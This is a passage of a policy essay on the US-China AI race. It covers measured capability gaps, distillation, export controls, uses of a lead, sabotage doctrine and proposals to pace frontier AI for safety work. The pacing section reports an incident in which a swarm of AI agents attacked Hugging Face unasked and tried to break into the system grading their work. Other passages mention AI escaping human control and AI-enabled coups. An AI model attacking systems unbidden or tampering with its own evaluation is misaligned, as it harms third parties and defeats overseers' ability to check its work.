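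At first, Huawei's exports would widen the compute gap, because each Ascend chip sold to Brazil or Malaysia would be one fewer for Chinese researchers. The harm to the United States would come later, as foreign sales helped pay for Huawei's next chips and governments with a second supplier had less reason to accept American conditions. The November 2026 rule can govern a data centre in Malaysia only because its operator wants American chips. Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide, so this danger probably won't become serious until the company can make more chips than Chinese customers will buy.

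## Whether a lead would last against copying and fast followers

American developers have about six times as much compute as Chinese ones. In the simple model without copying, that advantage would have given them a lead of 17 to 30 months since the controls began in October 2022. Most measurements put the best Chinese models only four to eight months behind. If American discoveries keep reaching China this quickly, better research can't produce a lasting lead, however much AI speeds it up.

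### Measuring the capability gap

Epoch AI has the longest record of the gap between American and Chinese models, based on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of this index has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and always by four to 14 months.

CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated in the spring that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. It used a method from school exams, treating models as students and tasks as questions, to estimate together how able each model is and how hard each task is. V4 scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4 has an even chance.

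The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as American models two months older. On a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. DeepSeek's own technical paper conceded a gap of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

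Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) did better with GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it matched an American model released six months earlier, and that at hacking it matched one released four months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested GLM-5.2 on hacking, and found a gap of four months on narrow tasks and seven on long simulated attacks. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models (those anyone can download) released in the first nine months of 2025.

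| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023, general ability | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |

Other reports give much smaller gaps, as percentages. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). These figures are compatible with the estimates in months, because a benchmark average that includes many easy tests will show near parity between models that differ widely on hard tasks. For example,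 V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on one set of maths competition problems that had become too easy to separate them.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 caused the same confusion in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best public American models at designing web pages and other user interfaces. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described K3's results on 41 tasks that involved building an attack from a known software flaw. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the best American models achieved it on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

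Hacking is also where Chinese developers have since gained most. In a joint report with the House committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that Chinese models no longer stay safely six months behind in this field. In September an American developer had found that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was then five months old. Five months is within UK AISI's range, but Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* put it about seven months ahead of the trend on hacking benchmarks. Z.ai therefore matched it sooner than American developers would have reached that level at their earlier pace.

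### What copying leaves in place

A gap of months is roughly what to expect if methods spread quickly and chips don't. Suppose that Chinese developers learn every American method immediately, that compute triples every year on both sides, and that better methods also triple what each chip can do every year. Effective compute (chips multiplied by software quality) then grows ninefold a year, and a follower with a sixth of the chips stays about 10 months behind (12 × log 6 / log 9).

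The measured gap is a little smaller than that. One likely reason is that a developer with few chips can still concentrate them on a single model. Another is that distillation copies a finished model's abilities as well as methods.

Slower copying matters much more when research is fast. The table starts from a sixfold gap in chips and shows the gap in effective compute when American methods reach China after a delay. It assumes that Chinese developers discover nothing themselves, so it overstates how much the delay would widen the gap.

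| Delay before methods reach China | Software triples each year | Research is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| 3 months | 8 | 94 |
| 6 months | 10 | About 1,460 |

At the slower pace, keeping methods secret for six months is worth less than doubling the number of chips, but at the faster pace it is worth as much as having 243 times as many chips. Automated research could therefore end the pattern of the past few years, but only if the discoveries stay secret.

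### Distillation

US agencies regard distillation as the main way Chinese developers keep up. NSA, CISA and FBI's *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and describes the practice as the core of their strategy. The agencies say it greatly shortens development and cuts its cost, but they don't say how many months it saves.

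*America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (Fudan University, 2026) argues that distillation is a widely accepted technique that Washington has recast as theft. The US agencies accept that distillation is generally legitimate but object to Chinese companies using it on American models without permission. This dispute over whether the copying is fair has little bearing on how long a lead would last.

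Kimi K3's uneven results may show the limits of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why the model was so weak at hacking. American developers put safeguards on the public versions of their models, so outsiders can collect fewer examples of dangerous skills. But four weeks after K3's release, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, from another Chinese developer, Z.ai, had nearly caught up with American models at hacking.

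Automated research would make distillation less useful in one respect, because a model's answers reveal much less about how its developer trained it than about what it can do. If an AI system at OpenAI found a way to halve the cost of training, Chinese developers could copy the resulting model's abilities, but they would still pay the old price to train their own models.

### Models that nobody outside can use

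Outsiders can't distil a model without access to it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of safety concerns about its hacking ability. This also kept the model from Chinese developers. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was planning a similarly limited release.

Access to the best American models matters even more to rivals who use them as research assistants than to those who train on their outputs. Anthropic expects this research help to bring Chinese developers closer to parity if Washington fails to act, and the help becomes more valuable as models get better at research. A developer that kept its best model for its own staff would deny rivals both uses.

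So far, though, this kind of secrecy has been brief. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic opened Mythos to the public in June, about two months after announcing it. Developers need revenue from customers to buy chips, but others can study every model they sell. Keeping a research lead secret for long would mean giving up some of that revenue, which would eventually reduce their compute.

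Measurements of public models also miss the models American developers use privately. If a company has had a much better model for six months without releasing it, the true gap is larger than the one CAISI or Epoch AI can measure.

### Papers, people, theft and known paths

Published research probably accounts for less of China's catching up than it once did. Leading American companies keep their newest methods secret, and Caixin Global reports that China now produces 41% of the top AI papers, so much of the open knowledge that Chinese developers use is Chinese. If AI systems make more of the discoveries inside companies, even less frontier research will be published.

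Staff who move to a competitor can take unpublished knowledge with them. Yao Shunyu, for example, left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist. If automation lets a company employ fewer researchers, it can share each secret with fewer people, but each of those people knows more.

Stealing model weights would be the most complete form of copying, but theft probably explains little of how closely Chinese models have followed US ones so far. A company that released a stolen frontier model would have closed the gap at once, and Chinese models have never come closer than four months on Epoch AI's index. A government could still use stolen weights in secret, and public tests wouldn't show it. Automated research makes the weights more valuable to a thief, but with a sixth of the chips, China could run only about a sixth as many automated researchers.

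A follower also saves effort without copying anything, because it knows what is possible. When OpenAI introduced reasoning models, other developers learned that the approach was worth the compute. Failed ideas use up much of a leader's research compute, so knowing what works could save a follower a great deal of computing. But Z.ai and MiniMax, like OpenAI, spend most of their research compute budgets on work other than final training runs, which suggests they still have to do much of the exploring themselves.

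AI could make this kind of imitation faster. An automated researcher could test many guesses about how a rival built its model, if it had the chips to run the tests. Nobody has published a measurement of how much this helps.

### Anthropic's two channels

The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for depends on ending illicit access to both chips and models. Chinese developers would then have to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American models reach in 2028.

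Closing the first channel alone would probably not be enough. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times China's compute. In the calculation above, with instant copying, an elevenfold gap in chips gives a lead of about 13 months. But the same calculation puts today's lead at 10 months, while the usual measurement is about seven. Reducing the 13 months by the same proportion gives a lead from chips alone of about nine months. IFP similarly expects even a gap of more than 100 times to add only several months.

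Anthropic notes that developers need a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively, so a shortage of chips would also limit copying. The White House issued a memorandum against distillation in April, and Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model* reports that Bessent has threatened sanctions on Chinese companies that train illicitly on American models' outputs. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and the distillation crackdown are among the pressures that may leave Chinese models up to nine months behind, which would be a longer lag than the recent average.

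The upper end of Anthropic's range, a 24-month lead, is much harder to reach than the lower end, which looks possible if the government enforces both sets of restrictions well. With 11 times the compute, a 24-month lead requires keeping American methods from Chinese labs for nearly two years, whether research continues at its present pace or becomes ten times as fast. Stopping distillation would not achieve that by itself, because Chinese labs could also get the methods through staff, theft or independent discovery.

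### A lead that grows and a follower that is blocked

A lead can last because the leader's discoveries keep making further discoveries easier, or because the follower can't get chips and models. Anthropic describes the first process in its paper, but its recommendations on chips and distillation rely on the second. A lead that depends on blocking China shrinks as soon as the restrictions or their enforcement weaken, so the United States would have to maintain them indefinitely to keep it.

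Blocking followers is difficult when there are many of them. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading American developers against dozens of strong Chinese ones. When one Chinese developer catches up and publishes its model's weights, the others can build on that model. Such releases may become less common, since Anthropic sees signs that Chinese developers are keeping their best models private.

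The evidence doesn't yet show that the US lead grows by itself. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) put Chinese models three to six months behind in May 2025, and the 2026 estimates are only slightly longer. In January 2026 Tang Jie of Zhipu warned that the gap might be widening, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. At the same conference Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. Both men had a reason to sound gloomy. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) quotes an analyst who thought Chinese executives might be lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia chips.

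If AI progress speeds up, a lead that stays the same in months can still grow in ability. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 index points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, so a seven-month lead is about eight points. If progress became twice as fast, the same seven months would be about 16 points.

If research became much faster, a single theft would matter less than a steady leak. At ten times the present pace, methods stolen in January would be badly out of date by April. The exception is a theft that gives a Chinese developer its first fully capable automated researcher, because that developer could then make its own discoveries. Chinese developers are also trying to build an automated researcher. Chow reports that Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's work on AI models, told an audience of policymakers and investors in March that her field already had an "actionable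 path" to models that improve themselves.

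## What a US lead is supposed to achieve

Supporters of the chip controls have at least three uses in mind for an American lead in AI. They may want the US to bargain with China, to build a dominant coalition of democracies, or to be the only country with the most powerful AI. These aims require leads of very different sizes, but supporters often move from one to another within a single essay.

A lead has a duration as well as a size. A developer that is 12 months ahead in 2028 might stay 12 months ahead until 2040, or lose the whole lead in a week if someone stole its model weights.

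### Bargaining, entente and unipolarity

Bargaining means using the lead to win terms on AI rules, trade or security. Anthropic expects talks with Chinese experts on AI safety to go best when the United States has a large advantage. The lead must give Washington something that Beijing wants or fears, though it doesn't have to threaten China's survival, and Washington must be willing to trade away some of the lead. A lead of a few months might be enough if it includes a striking ability, such as Mythos Preview's skill at hacking. But the lead would have to outlast the negotiations, and the first US-Soviet talks on limiting nuclear arms took two and a half years.

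In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, expand its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking tools. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority (the stick) and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its promotion of democracy (the carrot). As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and taking the same offer. Amodei calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

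Amodei thinks even a temporary advantage might be enough, but military superiority requires weapons in the field, and the coalition needs spare computing power to share. Each new member also makes the best models easier to copy, because more people have access to them. Amodei compares his offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that spread civilian nuclear technology from 1953. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States.

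Unipolarity means sole possession of the most powerful AI for long enough to settle the balance of power. The US monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 settled very little. In that time the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb. An AI monopoly could work differently because AI, unlike nuclear weapons, can help to design better versions of itself. Unipolarity therefore depends on the compounding argument much more than the other two aims do.

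| Aim | What Washington needs | Size of lead | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Something that Beijing wants or fears and Washington will trade | A few months, in an ability that matters | Several years of talks, then the life of the agreement |
| Entente | Military superiority and computing power to share | One to two years | Perhaps a decade |
| Unipolarity | The means to stop China from catching up or retaliating | Several years at today's pace, less if research speeds up sharply | Until China can no longer reverse the result |

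These figures are rough judgements, although the one for the entente matches the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for.

### From better models to power

Bauschard points out that a country can lead in cyberattacks, robotics or scientific discovery without leading in the others. In his view, a lead matters only if a specific gap in ability changes what one side can do to the other. Supporters of a US lead mention three main ways this could happen.

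Cyber operations are the fastest way to use a lead in AI, because they don't need factories. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers used Mythos Preview to fix more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. Intruders could use the same skill to get into a rival's networks. But an attacker loses its advantage as defenders repair the flaws, and Chinese users of Firefox receive the repairs too. Chinese models trail by only about four to seven months at hacking. A lead of that size might allow a few months of surprise attacks, which would matter most if the attackers used them to gain access that would last longer.

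AI could also speed up weapons research. Anthropic expects that a government could field a new AI ability in targeting or drone swarms within weeks. That is plausible for software that runs on existing drones, but new hardware takes longer. The political scientist James Fearon makes this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He writes that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still requires factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with one another.

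Suppose a weapon takes one year to design and four years to test, manufacture and bring into service. If AI makes only the design ten times as fast, the programme still takes 4.1 years, compared with six months if AI speeds up every stage that much. The claim that a short lead in AI would decide a war assumes something close to the second case, and there is little evidence for that assumption yet. China also makes most of the world's small drones, so it might build a good design sooner than the country that invented it.

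The third way is economic growth, which pays for everything else. Amodei has suggested that powerful AI could raise growth to between 10% and 20% a year. If the American economy grew by 15% for a year while China's grew by 5%, the American economy would gain about 10% relative to China's. After two such years, the gain would be about 20%. If China then matched the American growth rate, the relative gap would stop widening. An advantage of that size would help an alliance or a negotiator, but it wouldn't determine the balance of power.

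### China's AI Plus policy

China's government has put much of its effort into getting AI widely used. The State Council, China's cabinet, set out its AI Plus policy in August 2025 to promote AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. The policy aims to raise adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030.

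Using AI more widely could make up for weaker models, depending on how far behind they are and how fast AI improves. Suppose the value of each use of AI doubles every year. A country 12 months behind gets half as much from each use, so it must use AI twice as widely to get the same total value. A country 24 months behind must use it four times as widely, which is impossible if its rival already uses AI in more than a quarter of its economy. If the value doubled every three months, a 12-month lag would be a 16-fold disadvantage, which no adoption policy could make up for. AI Plus is therefore a good response to a one-year American lead at today's pace of progress, but a poor one if AI research accelerates sharply.

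The policy also depends on chips. Export controls limit how many users Chinese developers can serve, though less severely than they limit research, because Huawei's chips run finished models well.

Fast deployment also brings risks. RAND argues that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it is even modestly better at withstanding AI accidents. This advantage would matter most if failures spread through infrastructure, supply chains or labour markets. A country that uses AI in almost everything has more to lose from such failures, so AI Plus could make China more vulnerable even as it raises productivity.

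### Whether nuclear weapons still deter

China has about 600 nuclear warheads, and it could use them against a country that tried to conquer it. Fearon doubts that AI will change this. A government can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks. A perfect missile defence wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled into a city along drug-trafficking routes. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, no AI can predict the choice. A disarming strike would also have to work the first time, without a realistic test.

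A large nuclear arsenal is hard to destroy completely if each warhead's chance of surviving is independent. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 600 warheads, an average of six would survive, and the chance that none survived would be about 0.2%. But warheads share submarines, bases and command links, so a single breakthrough could disable many at once.

That is roughly what Amodei fears. He suggests that powerful AI might find ways to detect nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. It might also let one country take over another through surveillance and propaganda, without any clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. He accepts that these things may be impossible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

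Fearon's argument about invasion is stronger than Amodei's, because a country needs only a few surviving nuclear weapons to make an attack on it disastrous. Amodei's worry about propaganda is harder to dismiss, since nuclear weapons have never deterred propaganda.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes dominance below the nuclear level from a "strategic monopoly". If nuclear deterrence holds, a lead can still help with bargaining and the entente, but it cannot give the US full unipolarity.

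### Sabotage and preventive war

A Chinese leader who believed the compounding argument would have a reason to act before the American lead grew. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to answer any rival's bid for AI dominance with sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Strikes on data centres have a precedent, since Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

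In a passage quoted by the newsletter Import AI, RAND researchers conclude that such attacks are most likely when leaders expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) to bring rapid change, explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting lead for whoever gets there first. Those beliefs are very close to the compounding argument.

American analysts reason the same way about China. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to AGI. Those who expected the first country with AGI to gain an advantage recommended more aggressive responses. In August, CNAS (2026) recommended that the US government rehearse how it might prevent China from building AGI, and at what point it would act. It also advised the government to prepare to steal the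 technology if China got it first. Beijing could draw the same conclusions about an American project.

Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report suggesting that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI development. Taiwan is an especially worrying target because TSMC makes most of the chips that the American lead depends on.

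Fearon's view of nuclear weapons implies that if China's deterrent is secure, falling behind in AI won't be fatal, and Chinese leaders can safely wait. But Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, even if those beliefs are wrong. According to Anthropic, one Chinese cybersecurity analyst reacted to Mythos Preview by writing that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun.

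Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend MAIM against its critics. They argue that no superpower would let a rival turn an AI lead into permanent dominance, so the threat of sabotage exists whether or not governments want it, and they should try to make it stabilising. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is sceptical. One difficulty is that governments can count missiles and detect nuclear tests, but they can't easily tell how good a rival's unreleased model is, so they may not know when a project has become dangerous enough to attack.

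Anthropic regards a neck-and-neck race as destabilising and an overwhelming American advantage as a powerful deterrent to aggression. This may be true once the advantage is overwhelming, but China would be most tempted to attack before then, while the US lead was growing and China could still stop it.

The best evidence against the objection is that since 2022 China has responded to the chip controls by limiting mineral exports and purchases of American chips, and has not attacked American data centres. But the US gained only a modest lead in those four years, so they don't show how China would respond to a commanding one.

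Other RAND researchers recommend reducing how much depends on who leads in AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing defences against fast-changing enemy weapons. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds mutual restraint and assurances. These policies don't require a particular lead over China, although the US could combine them with chip controls.

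### Power at home and over allies

AI that gives the US a decisive advantage over China could also be used against Americans. Amodei worries most about how few people are needed to operate AI tools. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, but a handful of people might run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. Fearon cites research on "AI-enabled coups", in which a head of state, a military official or the head of an AI project builds an AI workforce loyal to one person.

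Fearon argues that if AI could give its owner almost unlimited power, it would make little sense to race for it, because no system of accountability would be secure enough to trust even one's own government with it. This is a strong objection to seeking unipolarity, but a much weaker one to seeking a modest lead for bargaining. *The Manhattan Trap*, a game-theory paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, similarly concludes that a race to superintelligence would endanger liberal democracy as well as peace, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*.

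Amodei proposed several safeguards in June 2026. Courts and legislatures would oversee autonomous weapons, perhaps through an off switch, and governments could not use fully autonomous weapons at home. Anyone facing government action would have a right to AI as capable as the government's. AI companies would need checks too. But he notes that Congress can take several years to act, and AI can change completely in that time. If AI advances fast enough to make a lead decisive, Congress would have little time to pass the safeguards.

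Allies would face a milder form of the problem. In Amodei's latest version of the coalition, each member keeps full authority over its own affairs, and any country that meets the coalition's standards can join. Members without their own chips or leading models would still depend on the United States, which could change the terms. The AI diffusion rule was a small example, since it would have set a chip quota even for Poland, a NATO member.

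Amodei's main answer is that the alternatives are worse. He doubts that an even balance of power would protect freedom, because each power could use its own AI to repress its own people, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. This is a good reason to want democracies to be strong, but it doesn't show that they need a monopoly. Nor would an American lead by itself stop China from using the AI it already has for repression. Tegmark goes further in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, arguing that the entente strategy is against American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

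### When the lead has done its work

A bargaining lead has served its purpose when the two sides reach an agreement and keep it. Amodei's entente would ideally end with the whole world in the coalition. Unipolarity has no clear end, because the United States could never be sure that a rival had permanently lost the ability to catch up.

None of the proposals gives a date or a test for relaxing the controls. Writers for Lawfare object that the race metaphor implies a finish line, which competition in AI doesn't have. Anthropic agrees and describes an ongoing contest for advantage. But if the contest never ends, a short "critical period" can't fully justify the controls, since someone will have to decide what to do when that period ends.

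A defender could reply that the US policy of containing the Soviet Union also had no end date, and it ended well from Washington's point of view. But containment lasted more than 40 years, and it didn't require the United States to stay ahead in a technology that others could copy within months.

### A bargain over a 12-month lead

Suppose American models are 12 months ahead, both governments expect the lead to grow, and Washington wants China to accept limits on military AI and inspections of its data centres. It isn't obvious that a growing lead would help Washington get China to agree.

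The difficulty is what political scientists call a commitment problem. Beijing would know that Washington could demand better terms next year, when it was stronger. Suppose the two governments divide 100 points' worth of disputed matters each year, and Beijing can expect 40 points this year but only 20 next year, for a total of 60. If Beijing loses 5 points this year by resorting to sabotage but keeps its share at 40 next year, it gets 35 and then 40, for a total of 75. Washington would therefore have to offer Beijing more than 55 points this year to make restraint the better choice.

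Such a deal could benefit both sides. If sabotage also took 5 points from the United States, it would end up with 115 over the two years, compared with almost 125 under the deal. But Washington would have to give China something early that it couldn't take back. Chips can't be taken back once delivered, but they shrink the lead. Washington could cut off access to American cloud computing, which makes that offer safer for Washington but less valuable to Beijing. China's limits on buying the H20 and H200 suggest that it would be wary of any offer that made it more dependent.

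The US could promise not to use AI against China's nuclear forces or its political system. China would have trouble believing the promise about its political system. Amodei, one of the best-known advocates of an American lead, has urged democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

The United States has tried before to trade a weapons advantage for an arms control agreement, with mixed results. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it offered to give them up once an international agency controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed first, and it continued to build its own. The United States had more success with the new intermediate-range missiles it later deployed in Europe. They were useful in negotiations because it was willing to give them up, and in a 1987 treaty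 it agreed to remove them in return for the removal of the Soviet ones.

If the US had a 12-month lead, Beijing would probably accept agreements that suited it anyway. Fearon thinks the two countries could share an interest in keeping AI-enabled weapons from terrorists. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither kind of agreement requires a large American lead. Beijing would be much less likely to accept inspections of its data centres or the entente's demand that it stop competing.

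A lead that both sides expected to stay at 12 months would be easier to bargain with. In the example, Beijing would get 80 points by cooperating, 40 in each year, and only 75 by sabotage, so Washington would not have to offer anything extra for restraint. The more firmly Beijing believes that an American lead will compound, the more Washington has to offer for the same agreement.

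## A lead as time for safety work

Instead of bargaining with a lead, the United States could also use part of it for safety work. If American developers were far enough ahead, they could slow down to study their models and fix their flaws, and still be ahead.

Amodei described this use of a lead in his early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. He accepted the common objection to AI regulation, that the United States would fall behind China if it slowed down, but he also wanted time to make American systems safe. A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding back its adversary. Speeding up leaves less time for safety work, so he favoured export controls. If they put the United States two years ahead, he said, it might spend six months of that lead on safety. He added that the approach might be futile.

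### From a hypothetical delay to a proposed law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei called for an actual slowdown. His reasons were the recent acceleration in AI research and an incident that summer, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked. The agents also tried to break into the system that graded their work. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

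He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when others first called for one, because models then were too weak to show the faults that worry him. Researchers can now study those faults directly. He believes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk. Under his policy, which he calls pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

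The plan has three steps. First, each leading developer gives outside evaluators the access an employee would have, which Anthropic has begun to do. Developers in democracies then agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. He also restated the third step, that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

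The speed limit, as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a significantly better model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic will meanwhile observe its own 14-day wait. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

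Rhodium Group argues that if full recursive self-improvement is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too, which makes the case for the tightest possible chip controls. Amodei takes a milder position, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as the view that the United States is already far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Amodei asks Congress for three of the bills that Feith recommended: the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act.

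### How much delay a lead can buy

A simple budget helps to judge between these positions. Let L be the American lead in months and R the part that Washington wants to keep in reserve. Let G be the number of months by which the lead would grow over the period if American developers went at full speed. Finally, let h be the share of each month of American delay that China also loses. The United States can then delay its own progress by D months:

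D = (L − R + G) / (1 − h)

In Amodei's 2025 example, L is 24, R is 18, and G and h are zero, so D is 6. The table assumes a three-month reserve.

| Lead now | Delay if the lead is steady | If it would grow by 3 months a year for two years | If it is steady and China loses half a month for each American month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 4 months | 10 months | 8 months |
| 12 months | 9 months | 15 months | 18 months |
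| 24 months | 21 months | 27 months | 42 months |

Chinese models have trailed US models by about seven months on average. A steady lead of that size would allow a four-month delay for safety work, far less than the year or two that Amodei wants. A delay that long would require a lead of 15 to 27 months, and Epoch AI has never measured one longer than 14 months. Rhodium Group is therefore right that a delay of a year or two would require China to slow down as well, unless the lead was already growing.

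Milder precautions add so little to costs that developers hardly need a lead to take them. Astral Codex Ten estimated that the main American safety bills of 2025, which dealt with published safety policies, tests for dangerous abilities and protection for whistleblowers, would add about 1% to the cost of training. Meeting the next round of demands might add another 1%. Together, these increases would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold. The essay estimated that selling China the B30A chip would have reduced that advantage far more.

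Amodei's waiting period falls between these extremes. Häggström, who thinks developers should stop altogether, supposed that AI might escape human control after six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, which he considers pitiful. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to what Amodei says he wants. But the real delay would be shorter, because people and older models would continue the research during each wait.

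A growing lead is less useful for safety work than the table suggests. A speed limit keeps the newest models out of research for months at a time, so a compounding lead would stop compounding, or compound more slowly, while the United States was using it this way.

China might also slow down without any agreement. *America First*, a newsletter essay, speculates that if developers elsewhere depend heavily on the work of leading American ones, slower progress in the United States would slow them too. This is plausible, but the benefit would come late, because Chinese developers would lose speed only after copying everything American ones had already achieved. Their dependence makes them less likely to overtake the United States during a pause, but it would not stop them from catching up.

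The same essay points out that American developers could release new abilities more slowly without slowing their internal progress by nearly as much. That would protect their lead but do little to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which would happen inside the companies.

### Spending chips instead of months

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that a budget measured in months leaves out the main American advantage, which is compute. He estimates that the US leads by only a few months in research but by nine to one in compute. He uses "pacing" to mean running research below full speed, for instance by capping the compute that developers use for it, while continuing to deploy AI.

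Parrack estimates that one leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good (a λ of about 0.5 in the simple model of research). The American developer could therefore match the Chinese one's pace with less than 30% of its compute and use the rest for safety and security. If it kept twice the Chinese developer's compute for research, it would still progress about 1.4 times as fast. On these figures, the United States could use up some of its lead now and regain it later.

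Parrack also thinks that pacing may slow development less than it seems to, because haste causes delays too. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. A country that slowed its research could also still use its chips for other things. If China put half its compute into research and the United States used only the same amount for research, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for other uses as China.

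Copying is the main weakness in this plan, because faster research restores a lead only if the results stay secret. Parrack accepts that the lead is an illusion if China can distil models or steal their weights, and he wants developers to use some of the extra time to improve their security. Until they do, the United States can't count on regaining the lead time it uses for safety work.

He also considers the possibility that China pools its compute and the United States can't. In the AI Futures Project's forecast, the American project has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as a pooled Chinese one. American research would then be 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as Chinese research, which leaves the United States much less room to slow down.

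### Rivals at home

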